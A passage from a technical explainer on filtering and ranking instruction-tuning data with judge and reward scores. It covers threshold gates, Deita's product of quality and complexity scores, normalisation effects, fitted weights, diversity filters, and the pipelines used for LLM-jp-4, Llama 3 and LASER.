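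As gates are added, judging errors also make AND lose more good examples and OR admit more bad ones. Suppose the judge wrongly fails a good example on any one gate 5% of the time, independently of the others. Five gates joined by AND then lose 23% of the good examples. With OR, a bad example that has an independent 5% chance of passing each gate has a 23% chance of being kept. AND suits a pool with plenty of good examples, where a few bad ones would do harm. OR is more useful when good examples are scarce or when each score catches a different kind of merit. When training Llama 3, for instance, Meta kept examples that either of two scorers rated highly.

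In an AND rule, the threshold matters as much as the number of gates. *LegalOne* (2026), a report on models for legal reasoning, describes a filter that discards an example if its overall score or any subscore is below 7 out of 10. This removes examples with a serious weakness without requiring the rest to be excellent on every subscore.

### The five gates of LLM-jp-4

A stricter AND rule appears in the documentation of LLM-jp-4, a family of open Japanese models. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, describe how they took prompts from public and in-house collections and had gpt-oss-120b write new reasoning and answers for most of them. The model did this at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The results then went through three filters:

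1. A mechanical check removed examples that did not separate the reasoning from the final answer in the required format.
2. gpt-oss-120b removed questions about the model itself, which the team covered with separate data.
3. gpt-oss-120b rated each response from 1 to 5 for accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality. Only responses with a 5 on all five remained.

In two-turn conversations, the judge rated each turn separately. If the second answer failed, the filter kept only the first turn. This saves good material that a gate on the whole conversation would discard.

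The number of examples left after filtering varied by source and by reasoning effort:

| Source | Prompts | Kept, low effort | Kept, medium effort | Kept, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN (mixed language tasks) | 105,120 | 74,612 | 83,170 | 95,585 |
| Nemotron chat | 30,000 | 22,257 | 24,891 | 25,552 |
| Nemotron mathematics | 50,000 | 27,040 | 35,774 | 31,363 |

These counts follow all three filters, and another source ended up with more examples than prompts, so they are only a rough guide to how many responses passed the gates. Still, more than half of the examples remained in every case here, even though the gates required full marks on five criteria. This is probably partly because the judge scores generously. In the *Bagpiper* test, the same model gave nearly everything a score close to 5, so a threshold of 4 might remove almost nothing with such a judge. The judge was also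 rating its own writing, which may have made it more lenient. Because detail is one of the five gates, even an accurate short answer is removed unless it gets full marks for detail.

Liu, Kawahara and colleagues used the gates to set a minimum standard, then limited how much most sources contributed to the final mixture. They packed the examples into blocks of about 64,000 tokens (the units of text that a model reads) and capped the number of blocks from each of these sources. FLAN at high effort filled 2,255 blocks, of which they used 500 for training.

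### A veto before ranking

Another design uses one score to exclude examples and a second to rank the rest. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) applied it to two large open collections, Tulu and SmolTalk, in *Fixing It in Post*. A judge model first rated each prompt's quality, and only prompts rated "excellent" passed. For single-turn examples, the response then had to score above the median on a reward model, a model trained to score responses by how much people would like them. For longer conversations, the judge had to give the responses 5 out of 5.

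An excellent response therefore can't make up for a mediocre prompt. The median is also a relative threshold, calculated from the single-turn examples that passed the veto, so about half of them are always kept, whatever scale the reward model uses. The requirement of 5 out of 5 was much weaker in practice, because nearly 90% of the longer conversations had that score.

The team tried the rule on samples of about 100,000 examples from each collection and kept about 80,000 in total. The veto changed the mix of prompt types. In Tulu, the judge rated 96.0% of mathematics prompts excellent, but only 33.9% of requests for information and 26.1% of requests for advice. Requests for information made up 25% of Tulu and 20% of SmolTalk, but only 12% of the kept set.

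Llama-3.1-8B trained on the kept set scored 48.76 on HumanEval, compared with 50.61 and 52.44 for the unfiltered samples. It also did slightly worse on IF-Eval, which tests whether models follow explicit instructions such as a required format. Djuhera and colleagues suspected that the strict gate had removed examples that taught these skills. They added a looser gate for categories whose share had fallen too far, which also admitted excellent prompts with somewhat lower rewards and "good" prompts with very high ones. An example stays if it passes the strict gate, or if it belongs to one of these categories and passes the looser gate.

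The looser gate brought back about 3,000 examples. The HumanEval score rose to 51.22, and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 66.64 to 69.45. IF-Eval fell a little further for this model but rose by 3.3 points for a smaller one. The HumanEval gain is only four problems, so the evidence for the looser gate is suggestive at best. Djuhera and colleagues chose the quartiles as natural cut-offs and lacked the compute to test others.

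### Threshold or budget

A fixed threshold works better than a fixed budget when the quality of the pool is unknown or changes over time. When Chen and colleagues applied the 4.5 gate to a version of the Alpaca data with responses written by GPT-4, it kept 13,721 examples, compared with 9,229 from the original data. A budget of 9,229 would have discarded about 4,500 examples that met the same standard. A fixed budget does more harm when good examples are scarce. If a pool has only 4,000 good examples, a budget of 9,000 lets in 5,000 bad ones.

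A budget is safer when the judge changes, because the top 20% of a ranking is still 20% even if the new judge gives higher scores. A budget also keeps training costs predictable and allows a fair comparison between selection methods. However, coarse scores leave ties at the cut-off. To keep 20,000 Alpaca examples, Chen and colleagues would have had to arbitrarily pick about 10,800 of the 30,000 that scored 4.0.

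A developer can also combine the gate with a budget of $m$ examples by ranking the examples that pass and keeping the top $m$, or all of them if fewer pass. The gate then excludes low-scoring examples even when the pool is poor, and the budget limits the cost of training.

### Choosing a threshold from a hand-checked sample

A histogram shows how many examples each threshold would keep, but someone has to read a sample to find out how many of them are good. *DKL* (2026) reports such a check for a set of test questions written from books. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct rated each question-answer pair from 1 to 10, and the filter kept only those rated 10. Even this threshold, the highest possible, removed only about 71% of the pairs that people had marked as ill-formed. It also cut one book's set from 425 pairs to 313 and another's from 2,269 to 1,554.

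The share of bad examples removed is only half of what a developer needs to know, since a gate that drops everything removes all of them. The other half is the share of good examples that survive. Both can be estimated by drawing, say, 100 random examples at each score level and having people mark them as acceptable or not without seeing the scores. Let $N_s$ be the number of examples in the pool with score $s$, and $g_s$ the acceptable share of the sample at that level. The estimated share of good examples in the kept set is

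$$\frac{\sum_{s \ge \tau} N_s\, g_s}{\sum_{s \ge \tau} N_s}.$$

Take an invented pool of 100,000 examples, with 20,000 scored 5, 50,000 scored 4 and 30,000 scored 3. Suppose readers accept 95%, 85% and 50% of the samples at these levels. The possible thresholds then compare as follows:

| Threshold | Examples kept | Good share of kept set | Good examples retained | Bad examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
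| 5 | 20,000 | 95% | 25% | 96% |
| 4 | 70,000 | 88% | 80% | 64% |
| 3 | 100,000 | 77% | 100% | 0% |

Raising the threshold from 4 to 5 increases the share of good examples by seven points but discards more than two thirds of the good examples that a threshold of 4 keeps. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many examples the developer needs. With 100 examples per level, an acceptance rate of 85% has a margin of error of about seven points, so small differences between levels could be due to chance. Before training, the developer can make the same table for each important category, such as code, to detect a loss like the one in AlpaGasus.

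Readers can judge whether an answer is acceptable, but finding out which set will train the best model takes training runs at two or three thresholds that aren't too close together. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) ranked a pool by score and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on larger and larger portions of it, in steps of 10%. Performance rose at first, fell as weaker examples came in, and rose again once the set was large enough. A developer who lowered the threshold step by step and stopped at the first decline would have missed the second rise.

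## Multiplying the scores

A gate treats all the examples that pass it alike, so it doesn't say which to take first when more pass than the budget allows. Deita puts the whole pool in order by multiplying the two scores. For an example with quality score $q$ and complexity score $c$, Liu and colleagues compute

$$s = q \times c.$$

Both scores run from 1 to 6, so the product for a single-turn example runs from 1 to 36. A diversity filter then goes down the ranking.

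Liu and colleagues give little reason for multiplying the scores. They acknowledge that there are other ways to combine them and say they wanted their method to be "as simple as possible to be practical". Their appendices compare several settings of the diversity filter, but they don't report comparing the product with a sum, or training a model on the examples with the highest products without the filter. The complete method scored 6.46 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.27 for complexity alone and 6.19 for quality alone, but the filter may account for some or all of that gain. The main argument for the product is therefore how it ranks the examples.

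### What the product rewards

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log s = \log q + \log c.$$

Ranking by $s$ and ranking by $\log s$ give the same order, because a larger number has a larger logarithm. Deita's rule is therefore equivalent to adding the logarithms of the scores with equal weights. The effect of raising a score depends on the ratio of the new score to the old one, rather than on the number of points gained, as in an ordinary sum. Raising the quality score from 1 to 2 doubles the product, as does raising it from 3 to 6, but raising it from 5 to 6 adds only 20%.

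A low value in one score is thus hard to make up in the other. An example with 2.5 on both scores even ranks above one with 6 and 1, although its sum is only 5 against 7. The following identity shows why:

$$q\,c = \left(\frac{q+c}{2}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{q-c}{2}\right)^2.$$

The first term depends only on the sum of the scores. The second is a penalty that grows with the gap between the scores, so among examples with the same sum, the one whose scores are closest together has the highest product.

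As the near-ties in direct scoring showed, one score can dominate the product. This can happen even when both scores span the same number of points. If quality runs from 4 to 6 and complexity from 1 to 3, each can change a sum by 2 points, but complexity can triple the product, while quality can raise it by only half. In natural logarithms, complexity has a range of 1.10 and quality has a range of 0.41. Such an imbalance can easily arise when a judge rates most responses generously. Before ranking, a developer can check for it by comparing the standard deviations of $\log q$ and $\log c$ over the pool.

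### Gate, sum and product on six examples

The table applies three rules to six invented examples. The gate requires a quality score of at least 4 and a complexity score of at least 3.

| Example | $q$ | $c$ | Gate | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | drop | 7 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 2 | drop | 4 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 4 | keep | 8 | 16 |
| D | 5 | 3 | keep | 8 | 15 |
| E | 3 | 5 | drop | 8 | 15 |
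| F | 6 | 2 | drop | 8 | 12 |

C, D, E and F have the same sum, and A's is just below it. The product separates C from the rest and puts F clearly lower. It also moves A a long way down, because A has seven eighths of C's sum but only three eighths of C's product.

With a budget of three, the product selects C, D and E. The gate also accepts C and D but rejects E, a mediocre response to a demanding instruction. The product is 15 whether the instruction scores 5 and the response 3, or the reverse. But the model learns to imitate the response, so a weak response may do harm that a simple instruction would not. A developer who worries about this can set a minimum quality score first, then rank the remaining examples by the product.

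### Why the starting point of the scale matters

Subtracting 1 from every score turns a scale of 1 to 6 into one of 0 to 5 without changing the information in the judge's ratings. The order of the sums stays the same because each sum falls by 2, but the order of the products can change. The table shows the products for the same six examples after several adjustments to both scores.

| Example | Original scores | 1 subtracted | 10 added | Min-max normalised |
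|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 176 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 144 | 0 |
| C | 16 | 9 | 196 | 0.375 |
| D | 15 | 8 | 195 | 0.375 |
| E | 15 | 8 | 195 | 0.25 |
| F | 12 | 5 | 192 | 0.25 |

A starts above B, but subtracting 1 puts it below, because its complexity score is now zero and no quality score can lift a product of zero. For any constant $k$,

$$(q+k)(c+k) = qc + k(q+c) + k^2.$$

The last term is the same for every example, so adding $k$ to both scores amounts to adding $k$ times their sum to the product. With a large $k$, the ranking is almost the same as ranking by the sum of the scores, with the product breaking ties. Adding 10 to both scores puts A only 8% below F, instead of 50%. A negative $k$ penalizes imbalance more heavily.

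Multiplying scores makes the ranking depend on whether each scale starts at 0 or 1, which is usually a matter of convention. The complexity scale in Deita's prompt starts at 1, while the accuracy scale in AlpaGasus's prompt starts at 0. If a developer multiplied AlpaGasus-style accuracy scores by complexity scores, any response rated 0 for accuracy would go to the bottom of the ranking, however complex its instruction was. On a quality scale that starts at 1, the lowest score leaves the product equal to the complexity score.

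Multiplying a score by a constant, by contrast, has no effect on the order of the products. Doubling all the quality scores doubles every product. It does change the sums, which would become 14 for F, 13 for A and D, 12 for C, 11 for E and 6 for B. A developer therefore can't make quality count for more in a product by multiplying it by a weight, but an exponent works:

$$s = q^{\beta} c, \qquad \log s = \beta \log q + \log c.$$

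With $\beta = 2$, D scores 75, F 72, C 64 and E 45. Squaring the quality score breaks the tie between D and E in favour of D, which has the better response, but it also lifts F above the balanced example C.

*H-MSAE* (2026) uses such an exponent with Deita's released quality scorer. It divides each example's quality score by the pool's average and raises this ratio to the power $\beta$. It then multiplies the numbers that describe which concepts the example covers by the result. Setting $\beta$ to 0 removes the effect of the quality score, and raising it gives quality more weight.

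### What normalisation does to a product

Developers often normalise scores before combining them, because the scores may have very different ranges. Min-max normalisation maps the lowest score in the pool to 0 and the highest to 1:

$$q' = \frac{q - q_{\min}}{q_{\max} - q_{\min}}.$$

When the scores are added, the division is the useful step. Without it, a measure that runs from 0 to 1,000 would dominate one that runs from 1 to 6, whatever weights the developer intended. When the scores are multiplied, the division doesn't change the order of the examples, and only the subtraction matters. It moves the zero point to the lowest score in the pool, so any example with the lowest value on either score gets a product of zero.

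In the last column of the table, A drops to zero because of its complexity score and B because of its quality score. D, which had tied with E, now ties with C, and E ties with F. If the developer adds one bad example with a quality score of 1 to the pool, C's product rises to 0.45 and those of D and E become 0.40, so D ties with E again. Because an example that nobody would select can change the ranking of the others, multiplying min-max scores is risky unless the developer fixes the limits in advance, for example at the ends of the judge's scale. Even then, an example with the lowest possible score on either measure gets a product of zero, however high its other score is.

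*CrowdSelect* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) normalises three scores before adding them. It first subtracts each score's mean and divides by its standard deviation, then applies min-max normalisation. Finally, it applies a quantile transformation, which replaces each value with its position in the ranking, spread evenly between 0 and 1. This is meant to give each score an equitable contribution and limit the effect of outliers. The last step alone would give the same result, because it uses only the ranking, which the first two steps don't change.

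Quantile scores would also suit a product, because both factors then have the same spread and neither dominates merely because of its scale. But converting scores to quantiles discards the size of the gaps between them. If nearly all responses in a pool are excellent, their quantiles still range from 0 to 1, so trivial differences count as large ones.

### Conversations with several turns

For a conversation with several turns, Liu and colleagues calculate the product for each turn and add up the products:

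$$s = \sum_{t=1}^{T} q_t\, c_t.$$

Adding up the products favours long conversations, just as adding up the complexity scores does. A single turn can score at most 6 × 6 = 36. Four middling turns, with 3 on both scores, also total 4 × 9 = 36, and a fifth takes the conversation to 45, above any single-turn example. *LASER* (2025), which presents Mirza and colleagues' selection pipeline, describes Deita's complexity score as strongly biased towards long sequences, and this summing may contribute to that bias.

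The order of operations also matters. If someone reproducing the method totaled each score over the conversation and then multiplied the totals, four turns with 3 on both scores would get 12 × 12 = 144 instead of 36, and two such turns would be enough to match a perfect single turn. If every turn had the same scores, the result would grow with the square of the number of turns.

Averaging the products over the turns removes this advantage. The four middling turns then score 9, and the perfect turn still scores 36. However, in an average a good turn can offset a bad one, and a good long conversation gets no credit for its extra material. The fairer rule depends partly on how the developer measures the budget. If the budget is a number of conversations, as in Deita, a long conversation takes up no more of it than a short one and supplies more responses to learn from. If the budget is an amount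 of text, a long conversation uses more of it, so the average is the more natural choice.

Another reason to be careful with the sum is that it could include turns the model never saw. Liu and colleagues trained with a maximum input of 2,048 tokens, so turns after that cut-off could still raise a long conversation's score.

### Fitting the weights to results

The product and the equal-weight sum both fix the relation between the scores in advance. The alternative is to choose weights by measuring which ones select useful data. Cao, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction Mining*, did this with a linear regression:

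1. They mixed four collections in random proportions to make 129 training sets of 1,000 examples each.
2. They trained LLaMA-2-7B on each set and measured its loss on 80 instructions with answers by GPT-4. A lower loss means that the model predicts those answers better.
3. They calculated nine properties of each set, including text length, perplexity and the score of a reward model.
4. They fitted a linear formula that predicts the logarithm of the loss from these properties, and chose a version with four of them:

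$$\log L \approx 0.0274 - 0.0078\,\text{Rew} + 0.4421\,\text{Und} - 0.3212\,\text{Nat} - 0.1520\,\text{Coh}.$$

Rew is the reward model's score. Und, Nat and Coh are ratings of understandability, naturalness and coherence from another model. Cao and colleagues then applied the formula to single examples and kept those with the lowest predicted loss. A linear formula allows this step, because the average of the examples' predictions equals the prediction from their average properties. A product of scores doesn't have this property, because the average of $qc$ over a set also depends on whether the same examples score high on both $q$ and $c$.

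The weights are hard to interpret. The formula predicts a higher loss for more understandable responses. This may be because the three ratings overlap, which can make the regression give one of them the opposite sign to correct for the others. The reward score has by far the smallest coefficient, but the size of a coefficient also depends on the units of its measure. When Cao and colleagues refitted the formula without the reward score, the loss on MT-Bench questions rose from 0.711 to 0.762, the largest increase from removing any of the four measures. Random selection gave a lower loss, 0.746.

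The selected data also helped only on some tests. With 10,000 examples from a pool of 100,000, the selected data gave an average of 58.65 on four question-answering benchmarks, and random data gave 58.74. With 40,000 examples, the averages were 59.25 for selected data and 58.95 for random data. The formula was fitted to lower the loss on GPT-4's answers, which did little to improve scores on these benchmarks.

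In *Learning Multi-Indicator Weights for Data Selection*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) fit the weights separately for each task and model. They normalise eight scores with min-max and rank the pool by their weighted sum. To test a set of weights, they put some of the top-ranked examples in the model's prompt and measure how well it answers a small set of validation questions. Bayesian optimisation, a search method, uses the result to propose the next weights. After 200 rounds, they train on the examples that the best weights select. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the search takes about 10 hours, whereas training a model in every round would take an estimated 220 hours.

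These were the fitted weights for GSM8K, the test of school mathematics:

| Score | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpaGasus score | 0.050 | 0.965 | 0.649 |
| Deita quality | 0.371 | 0.652 | 0.281 |
| Deita complexity | 0.314 | 0.029 | 0.675 |
| Deita combined score | 0.468 | 0.237 | 0.787 |
| Instruction-following difficulty | 0.700 | 0.675 | 0.467 |
| Number of reasoning steps | 0.679 | 0.271 | 0.101 |
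| Length of the response | 0.674 | 0.458 | 0.199 |
| Perplexity | 0.752 | 0.854 | 0.991 |

If the combined score is Deita's product, the weighted sum contains $q$, $c$ and $qc$, so by the algebra of shifted scales the search can choose any mixture of a sum and a product. The weights it chose differed between models. The combined score received one of the highest weights for Mistral, while complexity received almost none for Llama3. Song and colleagues conclude that which data is good depends on the model, with Llama3 benefiting from correct examples and Qwen2.5 from complex ones.

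The evidence doesn't fully support that reading. Several of the scores overlap, so quite different weights could select similar examples. The table also gives only one set of weights per model, so it doesn't show how much the weights would change if the search were repeated. Each trial tested 15 examples, three in each of five prompts, from a selection of more than 2,000.

The fitted weights selected better training data than the older methods. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K after training on 30% of its training set, unless otherwise noted.

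| Training data | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.67 | 79.08 | 72.10 |
| Random | 50.80 | 75.28 | 61.49 |
| AlpaGasus | 52.77 | 76.57 | 60.88 |
| Deita | 52.01 | 76.27 | 62.70 |
| Weights fitted to all three models together | 53.60 | 78.46 | 64.06 |
| Weights fitted to each model | 55.42 | 79.00 | 65.96 |
| Full training set | 58.61 | 75.36 | 64.67 |

All three models had already been instruction-tuned before the experiment, and as the first row shows, Qwen2.5 and Llama3 did better on GSM8K without further training. Even the best selection lowered Llama3's score by six points. For these two models, the fitted weights mainly made the drop in score smaller. Song and colleagues also tested two multiple-choice benchmarks. Their selection beat AlpaGasus and Deita in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, while Deita beat random selection in only five.

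Weights fitted to all three models together kept 42% to 80% of the advantage over Deita on GSM8K, so much of the gain doesn't depend on tailoring the weights to one model. Song and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include equal weights, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from fitting the weights and how much from using eight scores.

*Meta-rater* (2025) makes that comparison, though for pretraining text rather than instructions. With 25 quality scores, learned weights gave an average benchmark result of 47.01, and a plain average of the scores gave 44.65. The paper attributes the plain average's weakness to the scores' very different distributions. With another set of scores, learned weights gave 46.35, and an AND rule, which discarded too much text, gave 45.17.

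In DataMaster, by Zhou and colleagues, a language model chooses the weights based on the developer's request, so no fitting is needed. Following its prompt, the language model raises the weight of the loss on the response if the request stresses hard or rare examples. If the request stresses clean data, it shifts weight to a signal based on how much one training step changes the model's parameters. This method needs no trial runs, but it relies on the prompt correctly describing what each signal measures.

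Weights can also be chosen by hand through simple trials. In an experiment averaged over five runs, *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* varied the balance between its two scores and found that a moderate mixture did better than either extreme. Li, Yang and colleagues tried nine sets of weights for the three scores in *CrowdSelect*, which measure how difficult an instruction is for a group of models, how much their results differ, and how closely the results follow model size. With weights of 1, 1 and 2, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 85.5 on Arena-Hard, a test in which a judge compares two models' answers. Equal weights gave 81.8. But weights of −1, −1 and 2 gave 84.8, although they penalise the difficulty that the best weights reward. Such similar results from such different weights suggest that the choice mattered less than the best score implies. They also compared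 the weights on the same two tests that they used for their main results, which favours whichever set happened to do well there. Keeping a separate set of questions for the final comparison would avoid this problem.

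## Keeping the set varied

Each example is scored without regard to the rest of the pool, so near-copies of a high-scoring example also score high, and the top of the ranking tends to be repetitive. A pool of 300,000 examples might contain 400 variants of one request for a marketing plan, all with excellent answers. These variants make up 0.13% of the pool, but if the top 6,000 examples are kept and all 400 are among them, they make up 6.7% of the kept set.

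Whole sources can crowd out others in the same way. According to *LASER*, when Deita selected 100,000 examples from a pool of eight collections, Microsoft's AgentInstruct and WizardLM, which together made up about half of the pool, dominated the selection. WizardLM may score well because ChatGPT wrote its instructions with the same kind of rewriting prompts that Liu and colleagues later used to train Deita's complexity scorer. The selection included Deita's diversity filter, so skipping similar examples was not enough to balance the sources.

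Developers can deal with repetition at different stages of selection. Deita ranks the whole pool, then filters out repetition. For Llama 3, Meta grouped similar examples first and ranked them within each group. LASER sets a quota for each type of task before it groups and ranks.

### Ranking first, then filtering

Deita's filter compares embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar embeddings. Cosine similarity measures how close two embeddings $u$ and $v$ are:

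$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

It is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Liu and colleagues computed the embeddings with LLaMA-1 13B. Their algorithm, assuming that it compares similarities, works as follows:

1. Sort the pool by the product of the quality and complexity scores, highest first.
2. Put the first example in the kept set.
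3. Take the next example and find its nearest neighbour in the kept set, the one with the highest cosine similarity.
4. If that similarity is below 0.9, keep the example. Otherwise, skip it for good.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the kept set reaches the budget or the pool runs out.

The algorithm is greedy, meaning it never reconsiders a decision. When two examples are too similar, it keeps the one with the higher product because that one came first.

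The published description doesn't quite match these steps. Liu and colleagues call their measure $d$ a cosine distance, but keep an example when $d$ is below 0.9. Cosine distance normally means one minus the cosine similarity, so near-copies have a distance close to 0. Taken literally, the rule would keep near-copies and drop only the most unusual examples, so it makes sense only if $d$ is a similarity.

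Argilla's *DeitaFiltering*, the distilabel library's version of this filter, resolves the problem differently, by computing a true distance. It keeps an example if that distance is at least 0.9, which means a similarity of at most 0.1. It also measures the distance to the nearest neighbour in the whole pool instead of the kept set, so when two examples are near-copies, the filter rejects both.

The table applies the three rules to four invented examples, in order of rank. A and B are near-copies with a similarity of 0.97. C has a similarity of 0.5 to both, and D has a similarity of 0.05 to all the others.

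| Example | Similarity below 0.9 | Distance below 0.9, as published | Argilla's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | keep | keep | drop |
| B | drop | keep | drop |
| C | keep | keep | drop |
| D | keep | drop | keep |

Only the first rule does what a diversity filter should. The code behind Liu and colleagues' experiments would show which rule they used. Anyone reusing the method should check the code of their own version, or run it on a small pool that contains the same example twice and confirm that it keeps exactly one copy.

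To test diversity separately from the scores, Liu and colleagues first narrowed each pool to examples whose product of scores was within 2 of the pool's average. They then selected 6,000 examples in three ways. One of them keeps an example only if it has a topic or intention tag that the kept set lacks. The table gives the MT-Bench scores of the trained models:

| How the 6,000 examples were chosen | Strong pool | Weak pool |
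|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.82 | 4.34 |
| By new tags | 6.10 | 4.46 |
| With Deita's filter | 6.17 | 4.68 |

Deita's filter beat random selection by 0.35 points on the strong pool and 0.34 on the weak one. These gains are evidence against reading the rule literally, because a literal version would have kept near-copies and probably done little better than random selection.

On the weak pool, however, even the filtered set scored below the 4.93 from random selection on the full pool. Narrowing the pool had removed its best examples as well as its worst, which may have lowered the score more than the filter raised it, though the difference could also come from variation between training runs. The test used examples with average scores, so it doesn't show how much the filter helps at the top of the ranking, where repetition is likely to be worse.

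The choice of embedding model matters too. Liu and colleagues tried similarity thresholds from 0.8 to 0.9 with two models. With LLaMA-1 13B, the filter stayed well ahead of the baseline at every threshold. With E5-Large-V2, a model built to produce embeddings, performance fell significantly as the threshold changed. They speculate that LLaMA's embeddings reflect properties of the data that matter for training, as well as its meaning. Another possible explanation is that the two models distribute similarity scores differently, so the same threshold is stricter with one than with the other. Before reusing a threshold with a new embedding model, a developer should therefore look at pairs of examples just above and below it.

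### Clustering first, then ranking

A greedy filter also needs many more comparisons as the kept set grows. It compares each example it keeps with all those kept before it, so keeping $m$ examples takes at least $m(m-1)/2$ comparisons. That is about 18 million for 6,000 examples and 500 billion for a million. If the developer first divides the examples into $k$ clusters of equal size and compares them only within clusters, the number falls to about $m^2/(2k)$, or about 500 million for a million examples in 1,000 clusters.

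Meta used clusters in this way for Llama 3, the family of open models it released in 2024. Before clustering, it scored each example's quality with a reward model and with Llama 3 itself as a judge. A reward model score counted as high if it was in the top quarter. The judge rated general English examples on a three-point scale covering accuracy, instruction following, and tone or presentation, and code examples on a two-point scale covering bugs and the user's intention. A judge score counted as high only if it was the maximum.

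An example passed if either the reward model or the judge rated it highly. Meta used this OR rule because the two often disagreed and combining them gave the best recall (the share of good examples kept) on an internal test set. An OR rule keeps everything that either model keeps, so its recall can't be lower than that of either model alone. The result therefore suggests that each model found good examples that the other missed, but recall doesn't measure how many bad examples also passed.

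Meta measured difficulty in two ways as well. Llama 3 70B tagged the intentions in each prompt, with more intentions counting as more complex, and Llama 3 also rated the difficulty of each conversation on a three-point scale. The rest of the selection had three steps:

1. Cluster complete conversations using RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 that turns text into embeddings.
2. Sort each cluster by the quality score multiplied by the difficulty score.
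3. Go down each sorted cluster and keep an example only if its highest cosine similarity to the examples already seen there is below a threshold.

Coarse ratings would cause many ties in the second step. If quality and difficulty both ran from 1 to 3, their product could take only six values: 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9. The reward model's scores and the number of intentions could separate examples more finely, but Meta doesn't explain in its description how it combined the scores.

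The word "seen" in the third step also matters. Suppose B is too similar to A, and C is too similar to B but not to A. A filter that compares each example only with those it has kept drops B and keeps C, but one that compares each example with all those it has seen drops C too. Clustering can let both of two near-copies through if they end up in different clusters, because they are never compared.

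The similarity limit removes repetition but doesn't set the balance between subjects, so Meta controlled that separately. It trained Llama 3 8B to label examples with a broad topic, such as "mathematical reasoning", and a narrow one, such as "geometry and trigonometry". In each round of training, it adjusted the mix of topic, complexity and quality to improve results across many benchmarks. It repeated some high-quality sources several times and cut back others. The examples in the final mix were 52.7% general English, 21.2% reasoning and tool use, 14.9% code, 8.1% exam-style questions and 3.0% other languages.

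A quality filter can make a set less varied, as happened in Meta's work on code. For one group of coding examples, a judge gave up to one point each for correctness and style, and Meta kept only examples with both points. Benchmark results got worse at first, mainly because the filter removed too many examples with difficult prompts. Meta then revised the responses to some of the hardest prompts until they passed, rather than lowering the threshold, and results improved.

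Meta's account doesn't compare models trained with and without the clustering step, so it gives no measure of how much clustering helped.

### Setting quotas first

*LASER* puts the balance between tasks into the selection itself. It begins by sorting every instruction into one of seven types:

- mathematics
- coding
- generation, such as creative writing, summaries and role play
- reasoning, meaning logical deduction outside mathematics and code
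- brainstorming, which includes recommendations, explanations and classification
- factual questions with short answers
- extraction of information from a given text

Mirza and colleagues trained a small classifier to sort the data by type, using about 250 examples of each, and tested it on the 80 MT-Bench questions, which two people had labelled. It was right 85% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-4o, and needs far less computation.

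#### A quality scorer for each type

Sorting comes first partly because a good proof and a good poem need different checks. LASER uses four kinds of quality score:

| Type of task | How it scores the response |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | A reward model rates each step of the solution, and the lowest rating becomes the score |
| Coding | A code model judges whether the code is correct and rewrites it if needed; fewer changes give a higher score |
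| Generation and brainstorming | Qwen3-14B lists the request's explicit constraints, then a program or the model checks each one |
| Reasoning, factual questions and extraction | Deita's quality scorer rates the response |

Using the lowest rating suits mathematics because one wrong step can ruin a solution. It also works against padding, since each extra step could get a low rating.

For code, the score is the similarity between the original and revised lines, from 0 to 1. The pipeline halves it if the code is incorrect. A 20-line program that needs four changed lines scores 0.8 if it already works and 0.4 if it doesn't. The code model judged correctness accurately for 70% of 1,000 test solutions.

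For generation and brainstorming, let $n_{\text{exp}}$ be the number of constraints in the request and $n_{\text{true}}$ the number that the response meets. The score is

$$q = n_{\text{true}} \cdot \frac{n_{\text{true}}}{n_{\text{exp}}}.$$

A response that meets three of four constraints scores 2.25, while one that meets its only constraint scores 1. The score therefore favours requests with many constraints, even when the response misses some of them. If a request has no explicit constraints, the model rates the response from 1 to 10 and the pipeline divides the rating by 10, so the response can score at most 1.

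#### Learning difficulty from failures

The difficulty scorer learns from the mistakes of other models. Mirza and colleagues collected about 20,000 examples and tested 18 models on them, from a model with 135 million parameters to GPT-4o. They removed the examples on which every model scored zero, because these often contain errors. Let $a_{ij}$ be model $j$'s score on example $i$, between 0 and 1, and let $\bar a_j$ be that model's average on the dataset the example came from. With the sign chosen so that higher means harder, the difficulty is

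$$f_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(\bar a_j - a_{ij}\right),$$

where $M$ is the number of models. If a strong model with an average of 0.9 fails an example, it adds 0.9 to the sum. A weak model with an average of 0.2 adds only 0.2, because its failure is less surprising. Mirza and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B to predict $f_i$. On programming contest problems, its scores correlated strongly with difficulty ratings from people. It also avoids the strong correlation with length that they found in Deita's complexity score.

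This formula measures difficulty relative to each dataset, because subtracting each model's average puts a typical problem from an easy dataset at about the same level as a typical problem from a hard one. Errors in the tests can also look like difficulty. On some datasets, GPT-4o scored below much smaller models because it gave correct answers in a format that the scoring program didn't recognise. More than a quarter of the examples were open-ended, and their difficulty was based on GPT-4o's grades of only four models.

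#### From scores to a kept set

The pipeline multiplies difficulty and quality after min-max normalisation, with the 1st and 99th percentiles as the limits, so one extreme example can't change the ranking of the rest. For conversations, it averages the scores over the turns instead of adding them up. It then selects the data in five steps:

1. Set the number of examples for each type, with balanced shares for mathematics, coding, generation and the rest.
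2. Within each type, use k-means, a standard clustering method, to divide the examples into as many clusters as there are places to fill.
3. Take the highest-scoring example from each cluster.
4. Drop any cluster whose best example is below a cut-off based on the 75th percentile of that type's scores.
5. Fill the empty places with the highest-scoring examples that remain.

The fourth step prevents a cluster of poor examples from being selected just because it is unusual. The fifth step doesn't use the clusters, so it can add back some near-copies.

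#### Results on ordinary and skewed pools

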